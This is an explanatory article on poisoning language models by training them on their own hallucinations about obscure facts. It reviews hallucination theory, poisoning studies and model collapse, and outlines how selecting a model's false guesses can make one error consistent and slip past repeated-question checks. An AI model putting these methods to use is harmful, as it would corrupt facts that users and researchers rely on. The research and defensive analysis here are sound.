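# Training language models on their own hallucinations to corrupt obscure facts

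## What is the technique, and which parts of it have been shown?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Such models sometimes produce statements that are fluent, plausible and false, which researchers call hallucinations (or, less often, confabulations). Training a model on its own hallucinations is a possible form of misuse. Someone gets a freely downloadable model to invent answers about obscure matters, then adds those answers to the text used to train the same model or a later one. The aim is to make the trained model unreliable on those matters. The technique has no settled name, but it is a kind of data poisoning, which means deliberately placing harmful examples in a model's training data. No published experiment seems to have run the technique from start to finish, though researchers have tested several of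 its parts separately, with mixed results.

### From a wrong guess to a training example

Edvard Halloran, a hypothetical nineteenth-century land surveyor, was born in 1841. Like many real people in the historical record, he is mentioned on only two or three web pages, and only one gives his birth year. That year is a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in training text. When asked for it three times, a model answers 1838, then 1852, then 1846.

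Real models hallucinate obscure facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with a prompt requesting the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, but only if the model knows it. A leading open model gave a wrong date on each of three attempts. The right response was to abstain, that is, to say that it didn't know.

In the second stage the same person picks 1852, has the model write a short biography around it, and uses the biography as a training example. Researchers call such model-written text synthetic data. If the training works, the model gives 1852 every time instead of varying its guesses. That would remove a useful warning sign, because a reader who asks an ordinary model the same question several times can see the answers disagree. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reviews earlier work that found such disagreement to be a strong indicator of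 made-up references.

### Where a model keeps a birth year

A language model consists of parameters, usually billions of numbers, which together determine how likely each next fragment of text is, and it contains no entry for Halloran. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, sets these numbers. The model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what might follow, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the real continuation becomes more likely. Pretraining reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real continuation, which is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. This quantity doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, so the model learns from a sentence with the wrong year just as well as from one with the right year.

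The training text comes mostly from the web. According to *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026), small open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 learn from roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). All of Wikipedia is about 6.3 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of the lower figure, and nobody can check the rest of the training text line by line. Nor can anyone tell which facts a finished model has stored by inspecting its parameters. Brunello notes that the only way to find out is to ask the model questions and check the answers by hand.

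*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* used a controlled set of facts, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen, and found that models needed many passes over a fact to memorize it. Larger models still gave false answers on more than 5 percent of their training facts after 100 passes. Halloran's year appears on only one web page, so a model sees it far less often than that. The singleton rate, the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data, is one measure of how common his situation is, and it helps explain why models guess.

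Facts also share parameters with one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that after a model learned that "Bergadena", a made-up city-like name, is in Greece, it began to give false answers about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the name with a meaningless code, the damage did not appear, even with many new facts. The more a new fact resembles stored ones, the more it disturbs them. This matters for the technique because invented biographies of minor surveyors closely resemble true ones.

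Training continues after pretraining, and both of the later methods give a false answer a way in. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often by the same next-fragment procedure. Preference tuning works from ratings instead: it makes answers that people rated well more likely and answers they rated badly less likely. In the versions that Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe, the central quantity for an answer is

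log (probability under the model in training ÷ probability under a fixed reference copy).

Training raises this ratio for answers that get a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers that get a thumbs-down. Preference tuning is of special interest here because a person rating answers only has to choose among things the model has already written, whereas a person fine-tuning the model has to supply the example text.

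Many products add retrieval, which means the model looks up documents when it answers instead of relying on what it has stored. False text in those documents can mislead the model without any training. This technique targets the stored facts.

### What an open-weight release allows

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them, alter them by fine-tuning, and publish the result. Such models are called open-weight, though people often loosely call them "open-source". With a closed model, an outsider can only type questions and perhaps rate the answers.

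This sharing happens on a large scale. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report more than 250 million downloads for the top four models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and say many third-party adaptations are also widely used. They distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a corrupted model.

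Either route would work for Halloran. Republishing an altered model is direct, but it reaches only the people who download that copy. Putting the false biography on the web could in principle reach many later models, but only if their developers collect it, keep it and train on it often enough for the models to learn it. Pete Warden connects the two routes in *Why the Chinese Government Taught AI to Lie*. Writing about political censorship in Chinese open-weight models, he argues that distortions in a popular model will spread through the applications people build on it, and then through web pages that future models are trained on. The argument is reasonable, but he doesn't measure the spread through web pages to future models, which would have to happen for the technique to outlast a single model.

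### One chosen falsehood, or a whole region of doubt

Someone might want models to give 1852 specifically as Halloran's birth year, perhaps to support a forged document. Or they might have no interest in Halloran and want models to become useless on minor historical figures in general. Writers on poisoning often treat these aims as one, partly because the same words cover both.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025), for example, includes a "hallucination injection" task that trains models to state, in response to certain prompts, that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The researchers chose the falsehood in advance, and the task succeeded if the model stated it in response to those prompts. Making a model unreliable across an area of knowledge has to be measured differently. Accuracy must fall on many questions, including questions about people the training examples never mentioned.

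A model's own hallucinations are much better suited to making a model generally unreliable than to planting one particular lie, which an attacker can write directly. Any wrong year will do for general unreliability, and the model can easily produce many in a believable style. But an attacker who does not know the true year cannot tell whether a guess such as 1838 is false. Some guesses will be correct, so training on them unchecked would occasionally teach the model something true.

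Some people want to make models generally unreliable. TechRadar's *The Poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online campaign to feed future systems bad material until they become less useful. Others have pursued something similar for protective reasons. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) describes a way to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels by training it on plausible alternatives to the words it would otherwise have produced.

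Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, came closer to training a model on its own output in a loop. They had a model write text about 200 famous people, then used that text with existing unlearning methods to remove the model's knowledge of them. This also affected the model's related knowledge and general truthfulness. However, they targeted famous people rather than obscure facts, and they aimed to remove the knowledge without putting a particular error in its place.

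### Poisoning and accident

Model output returns to training data even without attackers, because people publish it and developers collect it to train the next model. The best-known danger of this retraining loop is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and, later, quality. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) notes that model output is more likely to return to training data as developers use up the available human text and the volume of machine text on the web grows.

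*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses intent to distinguish model collapse from poisoning. A poisoner crafts harmful samples according to a strategy, whereas collapse generally arises from natural drift in the data. Halloran's false biography falls between the two, because the wrong year arose without any intent to deceive but the decision to keep it and train on it was deliberate. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, uses the same lack of intent to distinguish hallucinations from human misinformation. A developer who later found the biography on the web could not tell from the text alone whether it was a case of poisoning or of natural drift.

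Which outputs are selected for training matters most. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own output, filtered by its internal judgment of what is factual, often improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on verified text. Retraining a model on its own output is therefore not inherently harmful. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies what happens when an adversary skews which outputs are used in the next round of training. This attack moves the model away from its users' preferences, but the paper leaves open whether it would also work on facts.

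### Who thought of it

No one person or paper stands out as the origin of the full technique, but its components are older. Fendley and colleagues trace the poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment with digital stickers on images of stop signs. Planting text online for models to learn from is not new either. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) write that many actors, from state-backed influence campaigns to commercial content farms, are trying to shape what models learn. A forum post, *Truth Preserving Constraint Acknowledgment*, describes an accidental version of the technique, in which fine-tuning a model on its own untruthful output amplifies its errors. The blog post *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* speculates that an AI-written site invents niche stories to poison models, but this is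 unconfirmed.

### The evidence, link by link

It is well established that people can get models to invent answers. *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sato, 2025) did this reliably across a range of models with questions that fused unrelated subjects, such as the periodic table and tarot. *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (2025) used hundreds of prompts, many of them about niche topics or nonexistent people, to produce errors that its system could then try to correct. Nonexistent people are an easier target than Halloran because every specific claim about them is false.

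There is also good evidence that training on false statements changes a model's answers. In *RESTOR* (2024), researchers replaced true details about real people with plausible wrong ones (Nelson Mandela's birthplace became the United States), had GPT-4 write training text around the errors, and measured how far accuracy fell. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that further pretraining on falsehoods overturned stored facts without a broad collapse in performance. *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) found more damage on obscure topics than on dominant ones. The researchers chose the errors in all three studies.

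Only part of the evidence concerns errors that come from the model itself. In the closest work, Hillel and colleagues sampled all their false statements from the model under attack, rated them up and trained it on the ratings. This changed what the model later gave as fact. But their prompts already contained the falsehoods, which the model repeated. The model produced Halloran's 1852 unprompted, and nobody appears to have tested whether falsehoods of that sort are easier or harder to train into a model than ones supplied in the prompt.

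The evidence conflicts on whether damage spreads from the trained facts to a whole region. The Milan result and *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) suggest that it can. In the latter, a model trained entirely on corrupted answers also gave false answers on subjects outside its training. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) discusses a case in which narrow training on nineteenth-century bird names changed GPT-4.1's answers on subjects unrelated to birds.

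The most direct attempt at the second aim, by contrast, failed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes training open models on synthetic misinformation to make them unreliable on knowledge relevant to biological threats. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the test of that knowledge, and the paper concludes that implanting incorrect information this way is "challenging at scale". It also acknowledges that its simple tests may have muddied the result. Even so, this failure should count for more than the successes, because the study tried to corrupt the models' knowledge of an entire subject, while the others mostly observed spillover from something narrower.

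The least supported part of the technique is the claim that errors pass from one model to the next, which is still conjecture for invented long-tail facts. Racca and colleagues model mathematically what happens when a generator's output is fed back into training, and show that defenses such as data cleaning and output filtering work under some conditions and fail under others. Their proofs concern language generation in the abstract, and don't establish whether a false birth year would get through a real developer's filters. A full test would have to collect a model's unprompted errors about real but obscure people, train on them, and measure accuracy both on those people and on similar ones left out of the training. It would then have to check whether the errors survive in a later model trained on the resulting text.

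## Why do language models invent answers about obscure subjects?

Training a model on its own hallucinations takes a supply of them, and plain questions about obscure subjects, such as Halloran's birth year, are enough to produce them. Models invent these answers partly because imitating text well requires filling in details they never learned, and partly because most of the tests developers use give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

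Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make both arguments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### Writing true statements and recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues ask whether a language model would still write falsehoods if its training text contained none. This assumption rules out an obvious cause of errors. The text may also include many admissions of ignorance.

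Their answer starts from an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, chosen at random, and a program has to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Then

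error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model accepts a false statement. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. In the second, the model rejects some true statements. If it is calibrated, it gives rejected statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Little of that can go to the true ones, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

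A model whose training text never mentions a person's birthday might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets half of the sorting test wrong. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.4 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

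The argument works only if δ is small. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models toward a weak form of this property. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the training text, so training tends to make that correction. In practice, pretrained models tend to be well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and worse calibration after it.

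A badly calibrated model can have an error rate below the bound. A model that always answers "I don't know" never says anything false, and neither does a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and declines the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. Their bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers of open-weight models often publish these versions too, so someone collecting hallucinations can choose a model the bound applies to directly.

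### Facts that appear only once

Before anyone proved a bound, researchers had noticed that models do worse on rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents relevant to each quiz question and found that models were more accurate on questions with more relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity.

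Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the pattern into a theorem about the singleton rate. Their first version left out questions and abstentions, and the later work adds both. It imagines a world of arbitrary facts, in which each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays then tells a model nothing about the next person's. If the training text contains N examples, the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in it, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

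error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or 364 for a birthday.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The singleton rate is then 20 percent. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this kind of result to "at least 20%", which is fair for very large collections of text. At the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8 percent with one million statements, and there is no guaranteed minimum with ten thousand.

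The share of facts that a model has seen only once predicts its errors. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of birthday statements in the training text concern people who come up once, about 20 percent of further questions from the same source will concern people who never came up. Even a model that remembered everything would have to guess or abstain on those questions, and a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does.

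Under the theorem, a model could still get Halloran's birth year right, because the year appears once in the training data and a model with perfect memory would know it. But real models usually need to see a fact many times to memorize it, so they are likely to guess his birth year anyway.

Real training breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Training text contains errors, the mix of questions people ask differs from the mix of statements in that text, and there are many ways to write the same date. Kalai and colleagues expect all three to increase the error rate. The theorem also assumes that facts are random, but breaking this assumption lowers the error rate, because related facts give clues. A model that has read that Halloran was surveying land in 1870 can rule out most years, so its guess will be closer to the truth and harder for a reader to recognize as a guess.

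The singleton rate doesn't account for every hallucination either. Books and articles usually turn up in many places, such as library catalogs and their authors' web pages, so few of them should be singletons, yet made-up references are a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

### Testing the relationship

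Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often statements repeated to move the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent. As the singleton rate rose, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

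That is half of what the rounded version of the theorem would lead one to expect. The reason is that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts it. Kalai and colleagues say that the experiments largely corroborate their theory. (Kalai and Vempala were also the paper's two named reviewers.)

If miscalibration lowers the bound, then deliberately adding some might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by fine-tuning four older language models on synthetic biographies that gave each person a birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. In one run, with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, they trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the time and then repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent. They argue that repetition makes the model overconfident about a few statements it has learned well,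 so it less often produces statements in areas where it can't distinguish true ones from plausible false ones.

Repetition was better than ordinary training at stopping the model from inventing facts, but worse at teaching it facts. Miao and Kearns also tested recall directly, by having the model complete sentences such as one giving a named person's birthday. The error rate on this test stayed roughly level after the repetition began. In ordinary training it kept falling slowly, although hallucination stayed high.

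The result also depended on the type of model. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination. Early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10 percent, and repeating examples at both stages had almost no effect in any model. The 40 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

One finding carries over better: repeating a small part of the training data can change how confidently a model writes. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become prone to producing the repeated statements. They repeated only true ones, but their explanation doesn't depend on the statements being true.

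### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because developers work hard afterward to make models more truthful, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early systems. Fine-tuning can also increase hallucination when its examples contain facts that are new to the model. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to the way models are scored.

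Suppose a model gives 1852 a 30 percent chance of being Halloran's birth year. On a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining scores 0. A guess pays off at any level of confidence above zero, even one chance in 365. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected score for guessing becomes

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

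and abstaining is better. With a penalty of L points, guessing pays only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of one point, 75 percent for three and 90 percent for nine.

Tests that count only correct answers rank models that guess above equally knowledgeable models that abstain. Suppose two models each know the answers to 500 out of 1,000 questions and could guess one in ten of the others correctly. The model that guesses scores 550 and gives 450 false answers, while the model that abstains scores 500 and gives none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers ten influential benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and reports that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

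Something similar happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

Kalai and colleagues then tested how a simple precaution affected the scores of four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below are each model's accuracy minus its published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

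| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, and in three of them it cut errors by about two-thirds. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, the models remained overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for an error. At a penalty of three points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

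These results show that common scoring methods favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from the scoring. Measuring that would require training comparable models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations do influence which models and training methods developers keep.

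### How often models guess

The models in the table also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro left about 1 percent of the questions unanswered and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. SimpleQA is a hard test, so the table's error rates are much higher than a user would see on everyday questions, but they are a reasonable indication of the error rates on obscure ones.

The most detailed figures for open-weight models are older. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models from 2024, ten of them open-weight. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the model's training data, so it used 5,000 questions built from Wikipedia pages, assuming all the models had read Wikipedia. It also included questions about things that don't exist, such as a printer from a made-up brand, for which the right response is to decline to answer.

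Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, treated the made-up subjects as real 86 percent of the time. The rate was 42 percent for GPT-4o, a closed model, and 7 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in the test. Size doesn't explain the differences, though. The rate was only 13 percent for the smallest Llama, compared with 24 percent for a version almost nine times its size. But the smallest Llama also refused 83 percent of the questions about real subjects.

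Llama 3.1 70B refused 52 percent of the Wikipedia questions, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same number of parameters, refused 20 percent. Correct answers rose from 30 to 40 percent of all questions, but wrong answers, calculated from the published rates, rose from about 18 to 40 percent. Accuracy alone would show only the improvement. Kalai and colleagues would predict this pattern, although Bang and colleagues don't investigate what caused it.

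The evidence for models released in 2026 is weaker. The blog Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The figure for GPT-5.5 only makes sense as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, because the blog also reports that it answered 57 percent of the questions correctly. That would mean GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of the whole test. The blog is a secondhand source and misinterprets the rates when it calculates wrong answers per correct one, so the exact values deserve little trust, but they do suggest that leading models still differ widely in how readily they guess.

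Someone who wants hallucinations only needs a model that rarely declines to answer, even if that model isn't typical. Several of the open-weight models that Bang and colleagues tested would work.

### Names that a model half knows

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, partly explains why a model declines one question and invents an answer to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal activity, on by default, that leads it to say it can't answer. A familiar name sets off other activity that suppresses this default.

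The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity associated with familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. It made a similar error without any interference when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named one he didn't write. Recognizing him was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

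If other models work this way, they would be most likely to invent answers about half-familiar names, because they would refuse questions about complete strangers and answer correctly about celebrities. Halloran, who appears on two or three web pages, might be just familiar enough that the model doesn't refuse, but too obscure for it to have stored his birth year. However, the researchers traced only a small number of examples in one model, and their results don't show how many mentions a name needs before a model treats it as known.

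Language models also give wrong answers when they confuse a person with someone better known. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the time. The models could often state the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately, so they had the knowledge but failed to use it.

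Hu and colleagues think that a model favors the association that appeared more often in its training data. Their mathematical account assumes that the prompt favors neither association, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains the deciding fact. They also infer the cause from the models' answers, without looking inside the models. Still, the idea is plausible for people like Halloran. If a much better documented Edward Halloran was born in 1838, a model might give that year for both men. Unlike a guess, this error could be the same every time, so a reader who repeated the question to check the answer would be reassured.

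## What changes in a model trained on its own invented answers?

Suppose someone asks a model for Halloran's birth year a hundred times, then trains the model on all hundred answers. On average, this doesn't change the model, though any single round of training changes it a little because a sample can leave out rare answers by chance. Selecting which answers to keep causes larger changes, and can turn a wide spread of guesses into one confident error.

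### Training on every answer

Say the model gives 1852 with a probability of 0.3. Each time it samples a year and trains on it, the training adjusts an internal score that determines how likely 1852 is. If the sampled year is 1852, which happens 30 percent of the time, the score rises in proportion to 0.7, the total probability of all other years. If the sample is another year, the score falls in proportion to 0.3. The average adjustment is

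0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

The same cancellation applies to every other year, including the true one, as long as the training steps are small and the samples are fresh.

Any particular sample will differ from the average, though. A year with a probability of 1 percent should turn up about once in 100 answers, but the chance that it doesn't turn up at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A new model that copied the frequencies in those answers would then give the year a probability of zero and could never produce it again. In the other 63 percent of cases, the year's new probability would average about 1.6 percent, so the average over all cases would stay at 1 percent.

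If the loop continues with no real data, every year but one eventually disappears. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting probability. Out of many such loops, about 30 percent would end with a model that always answers 1852. The average probability of 1852 across the final models would still be 0.3, although each model would give only one year. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the individual run matters in practice, because developers can't afford to repeat the whole process and average the results.

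Rare facts disappear first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that, in a simple model of this kind, the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text. If each new body of text is a fresh sample of the same size, drawn entirely from the one before, a statement that appears once, like Halloran's birth year, has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round and an 84 percent chance of vanishing within ten. The chance of vanishing within ten rounds is about 18 percent for a statement that appears ten times and close to zero for one that appears a hundred times.

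Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use a similar model in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* to argue that total collapse is a remote danger. They estimate that there is so much public text that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing it. That estimate is for when only one outcome is left in all the text, so it doesn't show that a fact that appears only once is safe.

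Real language models also forget less abruptly than these simple ones. They never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and fine-tuning starts from parameters that already store a great deal. *SIGMA* (2026) tested a mild version of the loop, in which every round restarted from the same base model and only the synthetic text changed. The output still became slightly less varied over 50 rounds.

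### Keeping only some answers

The earlier example described a model that spreads its birthday guesses evenly over 365 dates. If someone picks one false date and trains that model only on answers that give it, the adjustments no longer cancel. Each training step raises the chosen date's score and lowers the others, until the model gives the chosen date almost every time.

The training hardly changes the model's error rate on this question, because nearly all its guesses were already wrong, but it makes the answers much more consistent. Before the training, two answers agreed about one time in 365. If the false date reaches a probability of 95 percent, they agree about 90 percent of the time. The check that reduced errors on SimpleQA, asking twice and abstaining when the answers differ, would then rarely catch the mistake.

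The same thing can happen more slowly with weaker selection. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of 1 percent, the person is twice as likely to keep it as any other answer, and each new model reproduces the frequencies in the kept answers. The odds of that answer double every round, so its probability reaches about 91 percent after ten rounds. User ratings can also select answers this way, because people may reward some more than others.

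Some selection happens without anyone judging the answers. Most systems have a setting called temperature, and a value below 1 makes a model favor its most likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A model might give 1838 a probability of 40 percent, 1852 35 percent and 1846 25 percent. If each new model learns from text sampled at this setting, 1838 reaches 46 percent after one round and 89 percent after four. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists low temperature among the settings that strip rare content from model-written text. Ordinary model output on the web may therefore already favor the most likely answers, even if nobody has filtered it.

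Keeping every wrong year the model gives is still selection, because it leaves out every "I don't know". For the technique's wider aim of making a model unreliable about many obscure people, leaving out those answers may matter more than which wrong years are chosen.

### How invented examples affect other questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from fine-tuning examples about things they don't know. A model struggles to learn the answer to a question when it has no stored associations linking the two, but it can still do better on such examples by learning what their answers tend to look like. The researchers proposed that fine-tuning teaches the model a "blind guess", a single pattern of answers that fits its unfamiliar examples as well as possible, and that the model falls back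 on this pattern for other unfamiliar questions.

One experiment trained two versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In the first version's training examples, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On new questions about familiar material, both versions favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first version moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second moved toward B and C.

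In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions. When they gave it the true answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", it said "I don't know" more often as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a third version on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random, and how often it abstained didn't depend on how familiar a question was.

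In the first version, the training answers were all true. The model learned to answer unfamiliar questions with specific claims, and it made them up because it hadn't learned the correct ones. A set of invented biographies would probably teach the same habit, even if some of its dates were true. The model could then become less likely to abstain when someone asks about another minor surveyor, even if Halloran's 1852 date never appeared in those answers.

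Kang and colleagues also compared two scoring rules in reinforcement learning. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first rule also took away 3 points for abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The second gave zero points for abstaining, and the model increasingly abstained. This is a small, direct test of Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring encourages guessing.

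Learning unfamiliar facts can also damage facts a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined this earlier with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the original model each question many times, using ten different prompts, and grouped the facts by how often it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on facts from one group. In the table, "top answer" means the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next fragment of text.

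| How the original model answered the training questions | Test accuracy, short training | Test accuracy, long training | Accuracy on well-known facts, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer always on top | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Right answer sometimes on top | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right answer only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Right answer never given | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

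Facts that were entirely new to the model did the most harm, but mainly when training continued for 50 passes over the examples. The model learned these facts slowly, and stopping after five to ten passes avoided most of the damage. In a separate analysis of mixed training sets, Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy fell almost linearly as the model learned more new facts. When the new facts it had learned amounted to 10 percent of the training set, its accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower. On kinds of facts that the training set didn't cover, it was about 0.3 points lower.

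These results suggest a trade-off in training a model on its own hallucinations. If someone has collected 1852 from the model, the model already gives that answer sometimes. If false answers behave like true ones in this respect, 1852 belongs in one of the middle rows of the table. The model would probably learn it more easily than a falsehood it had never produced, but learning it would do less harm to other facts. Someone who wanted to damage a whole region of knowledge might therefore do better with falsehoods the model had not produced. This is an inference, since Gekhman and colleagues used only true facts, partly out of concern that made-up ones might behave differently.

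A model can also carry specific answers over to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which a model became more likely to produce the names it had learned as answers, even in unrelated contexts. It also notes that most earlier experiments, including Gekhman and Kang's, mixed different types of knowledge in training and tested mainly short questions, which makes it hard to tell which type of knowledge causes the harm.

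### Model collapse

Most research on models that learn from model output does not concern attackers. *The Curse of Recursion*, a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, introduced the term "model collapse" and distinguished two stages of it. Early on, a model loses rare content. In the late stage, it blurs distinct parts of the original data together, and its output no longer resembles that data much.

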